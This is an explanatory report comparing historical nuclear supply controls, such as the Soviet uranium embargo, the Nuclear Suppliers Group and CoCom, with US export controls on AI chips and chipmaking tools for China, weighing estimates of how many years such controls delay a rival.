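# How many years supply controls delay a rival: nuclear programmes and AI chips compared

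## What nuclear and chip controls restrict, and how delay is counted

Supply controls are bans or licence requirements that states place on exports of a good because another state needs it for a weapon or a strategic technology. The United States has applied them to nuclear materials and equipment since the 1940s, and other suppliers later joined it. Since 2019, the United States and its allies have also used them to keep China from buying the machines that make advanced computer chips, and since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI).

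Officials have seldom expected supply controls to stop a determined state for good. *Proliferation Control Regimes*, a 2012 survey by the Congressional Research Service for the US Congress, says that removing a state's reasons for wanting a weapon takes time, and that the next best option may be to delay the weapon for as long as possible. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo by Tang and Tran (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found no clear answer to whether Washington wants chip controls to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or only shape the conditions under which it grows. Years of delay are a suitable measure only if the aim is to slow that growth.

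### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing it is the hard part of most programmes, and the controls concentrate there.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and bomb designers want about 90 per cent. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine achieves very little, so operators link hundreds or thousands into a cascade in which each stage feeds the next. The rotors must withstand great stress for years, so they are made of very strong steel, aluminium alloys or carbon fibre. Centrifuges also need fine bearings, vacuum pumps and frequency converters that hold the motors at an exact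 speed. Suppliers try to withhold all of these materials and parts. Older enrichment methods, which force the gas through porous barriers or sort uranium ions in a magnetic field, need different equipment, so a programme that uses them is affected by different controls.

Plutonium forms in a reactor when some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. A reactor that uses heavy water or very pure graphite to slow its neutrons can run on natural uranium, so its owner does not need to enrich uranium. The owner must still reprocess the used fuel. Workers chop it up, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium chemically. They do this by remote handling behind thick shielding because the fuel is intensely radioactive. For this route, suppliers restrict reactors, heavy water, pure graphite, and the equipment and designs for reprocessing plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA),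 the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as enough that it cannot rule out a bomb.

### How the nuclear lists grew

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the United States at first refused almost all nuclear cooperation with other countries. By the 1950s, according to the Congressional Research Service, this policy had not stopped the Soviet Union or the United Kingdom from building nuclear weapons, and in 1954 Congress rewrote the act to offer cooperation in exchange for influence.

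Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, sets a condition on that trade. Members may supply fissile material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to make or use it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material comes under safeguards, meaning IAEA accounting and inspection. The article doesn't name specific items, so a group of suppliers called the Zangger Committee began work on a list in 1971 and published it in 1974. Officials call it a trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the safeguards requirement.

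In May 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. The following year the main suppliers, including France, which was also outside the treaty then, began to meet in London as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). A more immediate worry for the suppliers was that American allies were planning to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment to Pakistan, South Korea and Brazil. The guidelines that the NSG published in 1978 included their own trigger list and went further than the treaty by asking members for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, even to buyers who accepted safeguards.

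The trigger list covered goods made for nuclear use and left out most goods with ordinary industrial customers, such as machine tools, vacuum pumps and carbon fibre. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned how much Iraq's nuclear programme had relied on buying such goods. In 1992 the NSG adopted a second list, for dual-use goods, and its members agreed to sell trigger-list items only to states that put all their nuclear activities under safeguards. The guidelines are not legally binding. Each government writes them into its own export rules and makes its own licensing decisions. Dates matter when counting delay, because an item that needed an export licence in 1995 may not have needed one in 1978.

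### From the lithography machine to the AI chip

Companies train and run AI models on accelerators, chips that do vast numbers of multiplications in parallel. The processing capacity these chips supply is called compute. Nvidia, the leading designer, has no chip factory. TSMC in Taiwan, the largest contract manufacturer, makes Nvidia's most advanced chips.

Such a factory builds up billions of transistors on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. For each patterned layer a lithography machine projects light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch away or add material where the pattern allows. The fineness of the pattern depends mainly on the light:

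smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern. Numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k depends on how good the manufacturing process is, and its physical minimum for a single exposure is 0.25.

Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometers. They focus it through a film of water, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, so their limit in a single exposure is about 36 nanometers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML sells, use light of 13.5 nanometers and have a limit of about 10 nanometers at the standard aperture of 0.33. A factory without EUV machines can produce patterns finer than the DUV limit by multi-patterning, which builds one fine layer from several coarser exposures or deposition steps.

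Manufacturers label each generation of their process as a node, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The label no longer matches a length on the chip, as it once did, but a lower number means more transistors in the same area and less power for each operation. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A factory with a 40 per cent yield must process twice as many wafers as one with an 80 per cent yield to make the same number of working chips, so the fact that a country has made a 7 nm chip is little guide to how many it can make, or at what cost.

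A government that wants to limit a rival's compute can block sales of finished chips, forbid contract manufacturers to make chips for the rival's designers, or withhold the machines that make chips, and the United States has tried all three.

### The chip controls from 2019 to December 2026

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Under US pressure, the Dutch government lets ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse |
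| 2020 | The United States cuts the Chinese firm Huawei off from manufacturers that use US technology, and restricts exports to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker |
| October 2022 | The United States requires licences for the strongest AI chips, for tools bound for advanced Chinese factories, and for Americans who support those factories |
| July and September 2023 | Japan, then the Netherlands, require licences for advanced chipmaking tools, including ASML's newer immersion DUV machines |
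| October 2023 | The United States redraws its chip limits to catch models that Nvidia had adapted to pass the 2022 rule |
| December 2024 | The United States adds high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory beside an AI processor), more kinds of tools and 140 more organisations |
| 2025 | Washington imposes a licence requirement on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, then lets sales resume |

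The rules had generally been getting tighter, with the H20 an early exception. On 8 December 2025, however, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, carried this out through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. The bureau had previously denied applications to export such chips to China by default, and it now reviews them case by case.

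The new policy covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 15,800, more than three times the main limit of 4,800 in the October 2023 rule. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, far exceeds the new ceiling. An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order, that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those to American customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples of every shipment. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Tang and Tran point out that sending them through an American laboratory lets Washington collect its 25 per cent as a tariff.

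Few of these chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing, which wants its companies to rely less on American technology, restricted imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong and that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it told investors, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them, though the licensing policy remains in force.

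Chinese firms can also get compute by renting it from data centres abroad. The bureau moved to restrict this with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres anywhere that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Because chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand might end up in China, it also requires licences for shipments to those countries, with an exemption for qualifying American-owned customers. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang conceded to a Senate committee on 3 December that smugglers were also taking computers with its chips into China, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

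Congress is considering whether to write stricter controls into law, and three bills could be added to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which partly relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes their terms. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sold abroad. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. Negotiators have softened its treatment of equipment already in China, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools there instead of facing an outright ban.

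Of the three bills, the MATCH Act has met the most resistance. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch objections to it at a meeting of trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. ASML gets about a fifth of its revenue from Chinese customers. The Act was still not law on 8 December, when IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed on 3 December to attach all three bills to the defence bill. It also reported that Senator Ruben Gallego had since warned that the MATCH Act was too broad as drafted and might slip into 2027.

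### Delay and lag

Delay is how much later a programme reaches a milestone under controls than it would have without them. Lag is how far a follower is behind the leader at a given moment. Comparing two products gives at least a rough measure of lag, but delay has to be estimated, because nobody can observe when the programme would have reached the milestone without controls.

Suppose an American company releases a model in January and a Chinese company matches it in August, a lag of seven months. If the Chinese company would have matched it in June with free access to chips, the controls delayed it by two months. The other five months have different causes, perhaps a later start or the need to see what the leader had done before imitating it. If the Chinese company would otherwise have drawn level in January, the delay would be the full seven months, and if it would have finished three months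 ahead, the delay would be ten. As long as the controls do not change the leader's own pace, the delay equals the observed lag minus the lag there would have been without controls, which cannot be read from the release dates.

The choice of milestone matters as much. Controls may barely delay a country's first 7 nm chip but delay its millionth by years, because quantity depends on yield and the number of machines. A delay at one step also doesn't always delay the whole programme. If refusals make an enrichment plant three years late, but the team designing the bomb finishes even later, the refusals don't delay the first bomb.

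### Three ways to estimate delay

One method of measuring delay compares the actual date of success with an old forecast, which stands in for what would have happened without controls. If analysts in 1980 expected a bomb by 1985 and it came in 1990, the gap is five years. But that gap also includes the analysts' error. Intelligence agencies often estimate the earliest date at which a state could succeed, because a late warning is worse for them than a false alarm, and such forecasts make almost any programme look delayed. If the same analysts' forecasts were usually three years too early, only two of the five years remain to be explained, and sabotage, lack of money or a change of government may account for those. Some analysts already assume that the controls will work, so comparing their forecasts with the actual date misses the delay that the controls caused.

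Another method compares programmes that had foreign supplies with programmes that did not. This avoids the forecasters' errors but introduces selection bias, because suppliers choose whom to help. If they favour allies with capable industries, the supplied programmes would have gone faster anyway, and the comparison exaggerates the effect of refusal. If they mainly refuse the states that most want a bomb, the comparison understates that effect, because those states also spend the most and try the hardest. The nuclear cases are few and decades apart, and many programmes bought some items openly while suppliers refused them others. Chip controls have essentially one large target, China, so an analyst has to compare it with its own past or with how quickly Taiwan and South Korea once moved from node to node.

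The narrowest method takes a single item that got past the controls, such as a stolen design or a shipment of parts, and estimates how long the recipient would have needed to make it domestically. That is the time the recipient saved, and roughly the delay that blocking the item would have caused. The estimate depends on engineers' judgement and sometimes on the recollections of people with a reputation to protect. Adding up these estimates also counts the same months more than once, because teams work on several problems in parallel.

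The H200 shows how easy it is to miscalculate delay. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January rule would let Chinese buyers have just under a million of the chips, more than twice the number of comparable accelerators that Chinese factories would make in 2026. At the 2026 rate, the licences were worth over two years of domestic production, but if that production is growing, the factories would need less than two years to make the same number, and chips that sit in a Hong Kong warehouse save no time.

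## Three views of how much time supply controls buy

Few people who argue about chip controls estimate the delay in years. The AI Futures Project does, and it thinks strict controls could keep China dependent on foreign chip technology until the late 2030s. Nvidia's leadership, some Washington analysts and two scholars of the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc expect a much shorter delay, and several of them think the controls strengthen the industry the United States wants to hold back. Other writers care more about when the delay comes than how long it lasts, because a year could matter a great deal if AI is about to become far more powerful, but very little otherwise.

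### A bottleneck that takes a decade to get round

*Why America Wins*, a 2025 essay by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defends a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028. It starts from the group's estimate that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI chips in 2024, China 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent. The group expected these shares to change little through 2027, even if smuggling continued at the same level and Chinese factories made more chips. Chinese companies were paying about 60 per cent more for compute than they would have without controls, and were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies.

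In this scenario, a fivefold advantage in chips gives the United States a lead of only a few months because American companies divide their compute among many projects. The Chinese government puts two-thirds of China's compute, or 10 per cent of the world's total, into one national effort, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent of the world's total.

Chip factories determine how long the American advantage lasts, and SMIC has no EUV machines. If the United States keeps enforcing its rules poorly, the group thinks China may make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s. Robust enforcement, extended to key equipment and components, could delay that until the late 2030s. In the group's view, this would turn a slight American lead that has almost gone by 2030 into a strong one that lasts to 2035 and beyond. It thinks the stricter policy would cost a few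 hundred million dollars.

Strict enforcement would delay chip independence by roughly five years more than lax enforcement, judging by the gap between the two forecasts. The total delay from controls can't be calculated from these forecasts, because the group gives no date for a world without controls. In that world, Chinese companies could have kept buying from Nvidia and TSMC. They might have become independent even later, but they would have had far more compute in the meantime. For an AI company, the 60 per cent cost penalty is a more useful measure than the date of independence.

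Critics of the scenario objected that China has more engineers. The group answered with its own model of AI research, in which a thousandfold increase in first-rate researchers makes progress only 25 times faster, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In that model, having two to four times as much talent would speed up China's progress very little. This answer depends on the model being accurate, and the model describes a future nobody has observed.

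*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, argues that controls can make Chinese AI slower, more expensive and smaller in scale despite smuggling. FDD sees the black market as a sign of scarcity. Training a large model takes a great many matching chips running together for weeks, but smugglers bring small, irregular batches that rarely match one another, at high markups and without warranties or software updates. Lenders and business partners stay away for fear of the law. Chinese substitutes have slower memory, weaker links between chips and immature software. FDD doesn't say how many years of delay the controls cause.

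The leaks have turned out larger than that description suggests. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Each chip draws roughly 1.4 to 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so the total is about 700,000 to 1.1 million chips, enough to fill several very large data centres. Still, buyers would not pay smugglers' markups if they could buy the chips openly, so FDD may be right that the chips are scarce but have underestimated the size of the batches.

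The gap between the best American and Chinese chips has also stayed wide. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, wrote in 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still trailed Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Feith attributes much of the gap to the controls. But some of it would exist without them, because Nvidia was well ahead of Huawei before 2019.

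### Lost sales and a stronger rival

In May 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, called the restrictions on AI chips largely a failure. It argues in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* that designing a new generation of chips costs so much that a company needs worldwide sales of the last one to pay for it. A ban cuts off sales in China and gives Huawei the customers who can no longer buy American chips. Nvidia reported a loss of $5.5 billion from the H20 licence requirement alone.

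ITIF cites Huawei's Ascend line as evidence that Chinese firms recover quickly. TSMC made the original Ascend 910 in 2019. After the United States cut Huawei off, Huawei took two years to move production to mainland China, and by 2022 it was making the slightly better 910B. Two years is a rough estimate of the delay, and probably a low one, because TSMC's other customers moved on to better processes while Huawei was getting back to about where it had been. ITIF also reports that analysts expected the next version, the 910C, to match the H100 at 60 to 70 per cent of the cost. If Feith is right about the later 950PR, those analysts were too optimistic.

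The foundation would keep some controls. It praises the agreement with Japan and the Netherlands to withhold the most advanced chipmaking machines, especially EUV machines, and compares those machines to a fishing rod and the chips to fish. It largely agrees with the AI Futures Project on lithography, but they disagree about whether to sell the chips.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued harder than any other American for selling AI chips to China, according to a Straits Times commentary, *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026). For years he warned that the controls had backfired. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the ban, and he has acknowledged that its Chinese competitors are now "giants" (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). US rules explain only part of the collapse in Nvidia's share, since Beijing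 has also steered buyers towards Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

Huang has since softened his case. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, he still argued that the United States gains when the world builds its AI on American technology. But he left out the claim that controls backfire, and conceded that no company can stop smuggling alone. Two days earlier, according to Mollman, House members had questioned him for more than 11 hours about Nvidia's business dealings and their bearing on national security. Others still argue that controls backfire. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, published in November 2026, Mueller wrote that Washington is creating the rival it fears by pushing Chinese firms towards local suppliers.

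Sceptics can also point to the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two or three months, down from an estimated 12 to 14, even though the United States kept tightening its rules while the gap shrank. This proves that the controls did not keep China from catching up, but they may still have delayed it.

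### Three lessons from CoCom

From 1949 to 1994, the United States tried to hold back an earlier large industrial rival, the Soviet bloc. Through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), it agreed with most other NATO members and Japan on lists of technology to withhold. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), the Dartmouth College political scientists Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom, and they think each applies with more force to China.

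They argue that control lists grow even when governments mean to keep them short. American officials began by withholding particular products. In 1976 the Bucy Report, which shaped Pentagon policy, argued that design and manufacturing know-how mattered more than products, and the Defense Department drew up a list of fifteen broad fields that included software, sensors and advanced optics. Presidents also tightened export controls to punish Soviet conduct, such as the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky. Congress pressed for tighter controls too. When the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan in 1979, some of its units had trucks from a factory with Western equipment, and after the outcry officials would rather refuse a licence than have to defend granting one. In the 1980s the Pentagon was still restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

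Each addition to the control list gives officials more licence applications to review and puts more of allies' trade at risk, so enforcement gets weaker as the list gets longer. The chip rules have followed this course. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, promised a "high fence" around a "small yard", meaning strict controls on a small set of technologies. But the administration extended licensing to 43 more countries in October 2023, to catch chips on their way to China, and added 24 types of chipmaking tool in December 2024.

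The second lesson is that a determined buyer gets much of what it wants despite controls. By the early 1980s, about a thousand agents of the KGB, the Soviet security service, were working to steal foreign technology. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Members of CoCom also granted themselves exceptions, thousands a year during the détente of the 1970s. One exception let an American firm sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke the rules, and the Soviet Union used their milling machines to make quieter submarine propellers.

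Even so, Soviet industry stayed behind, and Lind and Mastanduno attribute this mainly to central planning. Factory managers had quotas to meet, and adopting new technology made that harder. In one case plant managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western production plant, the West had newer technology. If the Soviet Union's own economy caused most of its lag, an embargo would probably delay China less. Chinese companies compete on world markets and have absorbed foreign technology well in solar panels and batteries. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm chip from SMIC.

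The last lesson is that allies may resist controls that disrupt their trade. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States tried to stop a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe by extending its sanctions to European companies. European governments told their firms to ignore the order and honour their contracts, even though the Soviet bloc never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the members' trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding critical minerals.

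There is also no modern CoCom to make controls take effect in all allied countries at once. Japan and the Netherlands restricted chipmaking tools most of a year after the United States did, and Chinese firms stockpiled lithography machines in the meantime. Pressing allies harder can also hurt American firms. American satellite makers' share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005, as foreign firms designed out American parts to escape American rules.

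It is hard to say how much time CoCom gained. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Defense Department later used documents from a Soviet defector to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Both estimates measure the American lead, not how much the controls added to it. They are also hard to reconcile, and both come from officials who had an interest in the controls.

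The Pentagon's figures can also support the other side. If evasion saved Soviet industry about six years, better enforcement might have preserved most of that delay, which is close to what the AI Futures Project says about chips. Lind and Mastanduno accept that the embargo probably mattered, but doubt that anyone can separate its effect from that of central planning. They expect such controls to work best in the short term, before the target adapts.

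### When a short delay is enough

If the effect of controls fades, their value depends on what happens before it does. In *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, Sullivan and Tal Feldman asked whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence, meaning systems that far surpass people at all mental tasks, or level off for a long time. They argued that if superintelligence is within reach, rivals would find it hard to copy, and the United States should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain.

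Suppose the controls put Chinese laboratories a year behind in 2028 but not at all in 2035, because by then Chinese factories can make all the chips the laboratories need. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, its American developer has a year in which no Chinese laboratory can match it. If it arrives in 2035, the controls provide no lead, and American suppliers have lost years of Chinese sales. The AI Futures Project accepts this logic. It expects AI to start rapidly accelerating its own development in 2027 or 2028, and concedes that China will be in a strong position if that happens only in the 2030s.

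In February 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published the case for loosening the controls in *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right*. According to the paper, a blockade made sense if a delay of a few years would let American firms reach superintelligence first and keep a permanent advantage. But progress from larger models seemed to have stalled, and the leading models had become hard to tell apart. Chinese companies had built a good coding model, GLM-5, entirely on domestic chips. In those conditions the controls would mainly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market.

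The plateau didn't last. In September, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer, and called for developers to slow down because of it. The Brookings test is still reasonable, but it now favours strict controls. The article's other objection, that Chinese firms built capable models while the controls were in force, is unaffected.

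Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) had already replied to that objection in *Securing the AGI Laurel*. He argued that the controls are aimed at AI rather than semiconductors. Planners in Washington want to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities. On that reading, the controls fail if China can gather enough compute in one place for at least one laboratory to keep up, and a 7 nm phone chip from SMIC doesn't prove that it can.

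Harithas, writing for CSIS, thought that China could match the largest American training runs for the time being. Those runs used about 100,000 chips, which China could assemble from smuggled, modified and domestic ones. He projected that at the end of 2025 there would be 14.3 million AI accelerators in the United States and 4.6 million in China, not counting smuggled ones. By 2030, if the trend held, a single leading model would need millions of chips, and improvised clusters would no longer be enough. Harithas therefore expects controls to have more effect later, whereas Lind and Mastanduno expect them to have less. Both views could be right about the forces they describe, and the outcome depends on whether the compute that a leading model needs grows faster than the supply that China can put together.

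Anthropic thinks chips are decisive and time is short. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate on 2 December 2025, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. The company's policy paper *2028* (2026), released in May, argues that AI is moving so fast that democracies have only a limited period to set the terms of the competition. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that the paper cites an analysis estimating that Huawei would reach only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total compute in 2026.

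In June, Amodei (2026) gave a more modest reason for chip controls in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, listing them among policies that keep options open until governments can see what is coming. That argument depends only on the belief that a lead is hard to recover once lost, so it does not require an estimate of how many years the controls buy.

Critics question both Anthropic's reasoning and its motives. ChinAI's newsletter essay *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of overconfidence in its beliefs and of ignoring evidence against them. In September 2026, a Global Times article on People's Daily Online, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, attributed Amodei's warnings about a Chinese lead to fear of competition. Anthropic does gain if its Chinese rivals are short of chips, and Nvidia gains by selling to them, so neither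 company's claims should be treated as decisive.

The argument from timing also assumes that whoever gets there first keeps a lasting advantage. Asia Society disputes this, arguing that AI models are quickly becoming interchangeable commodities. If a follower can match each new model within months and suffers no permanent harm from the wait, even a well-timed delay gains little.

### Where the views part

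Much of this disagreement is about facts. Both sides can cite past embargoes as evidence until someone establishes how long the refusal of equipment delayed particular nuclear programmes. Even when a programme was late, the delay may have had other causes, as it did in Soviet microelectronics. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that many later programmes were slow because they were badly managed, and the physicist Scott Kemp argues that states can build simple centrifuges with little foreign help.

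For chips, much of the delay depends on how far SMIC can get with the DUV machines it already owns. If multi-patterning gives it enough working chips at a bearable cost, the ban on EUV machines causes little delay for now. After that, the delay depends on when Chinese firms can build EUV machines themselves. ITIF believes the controls have sped up the development of China's chip industry, while FDD replies that Beijing has been investing heavily in it since 2014.

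It is also unclear how a chip shortage affects AI models. Anthropic and the AI Futures Project expect the side with more compute to win. Chinese laboratories have much less compute but have so far stayed within months of the leaders. Either they have found lasting ways to use compute more efficiently, or the shortage has yet to take full effect.

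## Early denials: the Soviet Union, China and France

Between 1944 and the late 1960s, three states with strong science built nuclear weapons after a supplier had refused them something they needed. The United States and Britain tried to keep uranium from the Soviet Union, the Soviet Union abandoned half-built plants in China, and the United States denied France the largest American computers. These states resemble today's China in size and scientific talent more than most states that later sought nuclear weapons do.

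### Cornering the uranium market

In June 1944 the American and British governments created the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium worldwide. Its chairman, General Leslie Groves, ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), Groves wanted to supply his project and control the world market. Supplying the project was easier than controlling the market. By the end of 1946 the project had acquired about 9,100 tonnes of uranium, more than two-thirds of it from the Belgian Congo, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*.

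In a secret letter of 3 December 1945, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves (1945) reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of the output of the states then mining uranium. They had 60 per cent of the large, poorer deposits that companies could open soon, and Sweden had the rest. They had only 35 per cent of the low-grade deposits that might come into use after ten years or more if cost were ignored, and Russia and Argentina had the other 65 per cent. Groves conceded that complete control was impossible.

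He was confident about the near term because he thought that an atomic programme needed a working stock of at least 100 tons, and that Soviet ore would stay in the ground unless Moscow ignored the cost of mining it. But Soviet physicists had already found more than 100 tons in Germany, and Moscow did ignore the cost. Stalin told the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, in January 1946 to spare no expense, according to the Stanford historian David Holloway, author of *Stalin and the Bomb*, in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and over 100,000 more prospected and mined in the Soviet Union. Prisoners worked the Central Asian deposits, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books.

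### Groves's forecast and the test of 1949

Groves expected the American monopoly to last a long time, and War on the Rocks traces his confidence to the testimony of industrialists. In June 1948 he told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union would have needed at least a decade to build a bomb, even if the United States had sent it the complete blueprints on the day of victory over Japan. The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium by forcing it through porous barriers, had alone required 12,000 construction drawings.

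Other forecasts varied widely. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 assessment that the Soviet Union would need five years to build a bomb, until about 1951. Arthur Compton, who had directed the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, said in 1948 that it would take until at least 1952 and that he would not be surprised if it took until 1970. According to Houghton (2013), *The Principal Uncertainty*, American intelligence, scientists and political leaders agreed on 1953 as the earliest probable date. In July 1948 the CIA estimated that mid-1953 was the most probable date but that mid-1950 was possible.

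The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years before the forecast date of 1953. Using that forecast as the baseline would imply that the uranium embargo caused a delay of minus four years, which is absurd. The forecasters had expected the ore shortage to hold the Soviet Union back and had underestimated its industry. Many of them also didn't know how much its spies had learned. According to the Carnegie Corporation (1995), Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had passed on key information about implosion, the method of detonating a plutonium bomb. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have gone ahead without such intelligence, though more slowly.

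### A year saved by German uranium

The Soviet project did lack uranium. Oleynikov (2000) reports in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* that Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide in May 1945. Its first experimental reactor, F-1, would need about 46 tons of uranium, and the first reactor for making plutonium would need 150 tons. Holloway says that in August Soviet officials still did not know where the uranium would come from.

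The Soviet Union got its first large supply of uranium by searching defeated Germany. One team found nearly 100 tons of oxide at a plant in Oranienburg that American aircraft had bombed. The physicists Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, unaware of this find, learned from records at a Berlin plant that a company had shipped several hundred tons of uranium, but not where it had gone. Kikoin had Soviet counterintelligence arrest one of the company's managers, who admitted under interrogation that the uranium was in a town called Neustadt. Germany had about twenty Neustadts, ten of them in the Soviet zone, and Khariton and Kikoin visited nine before they found more than 100 tons at a tannery in the tenth. Kurchatov put the total from Germany at 300 tons of uranium compounds. American troops had meanwhile removed about 1,000 tons from an area they were due to hand over to the Soviet army.

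Holloway and Oleynikov both attribute the estimate that this uranium saved a year to Kurchatov, as reported by Khariton. Holloway says it saved the year on the experimental reactor, while Oleynikov says it saved it on the atomic project as a whole. Kurchatov knew better than anyone how much uranium he had and needed, but historians got the figure from Khariton, who had helped to find the barrels.

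The dates make it plausible that the seized oxide saved a year on the reactor. F-1 began operating on 25 December 1946, but the factory that made its fuel, at Elektrostal near Moscow, did not open a workshop to process rich imported ore until the first half of 1947. Without the seized oxide, F-1 would probably have had to wait for that workshop to produce several dozen tons, unless the shortage had led officials to build the workshop sooner.

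It is less certain that the bomb would also have been a year late. The plutonium reactor started in June 1948, and by then the East German mines, where Soviet geologists had identified large deposits in 1946, could have supplied some of its fuel. Holloway (2004), in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, also mentions problems in starting up that reactor. These would have added to any delay from a fuel shortage, because they arose after the fuel was ready. A saving of six months to a year on the bomb fits these facts.

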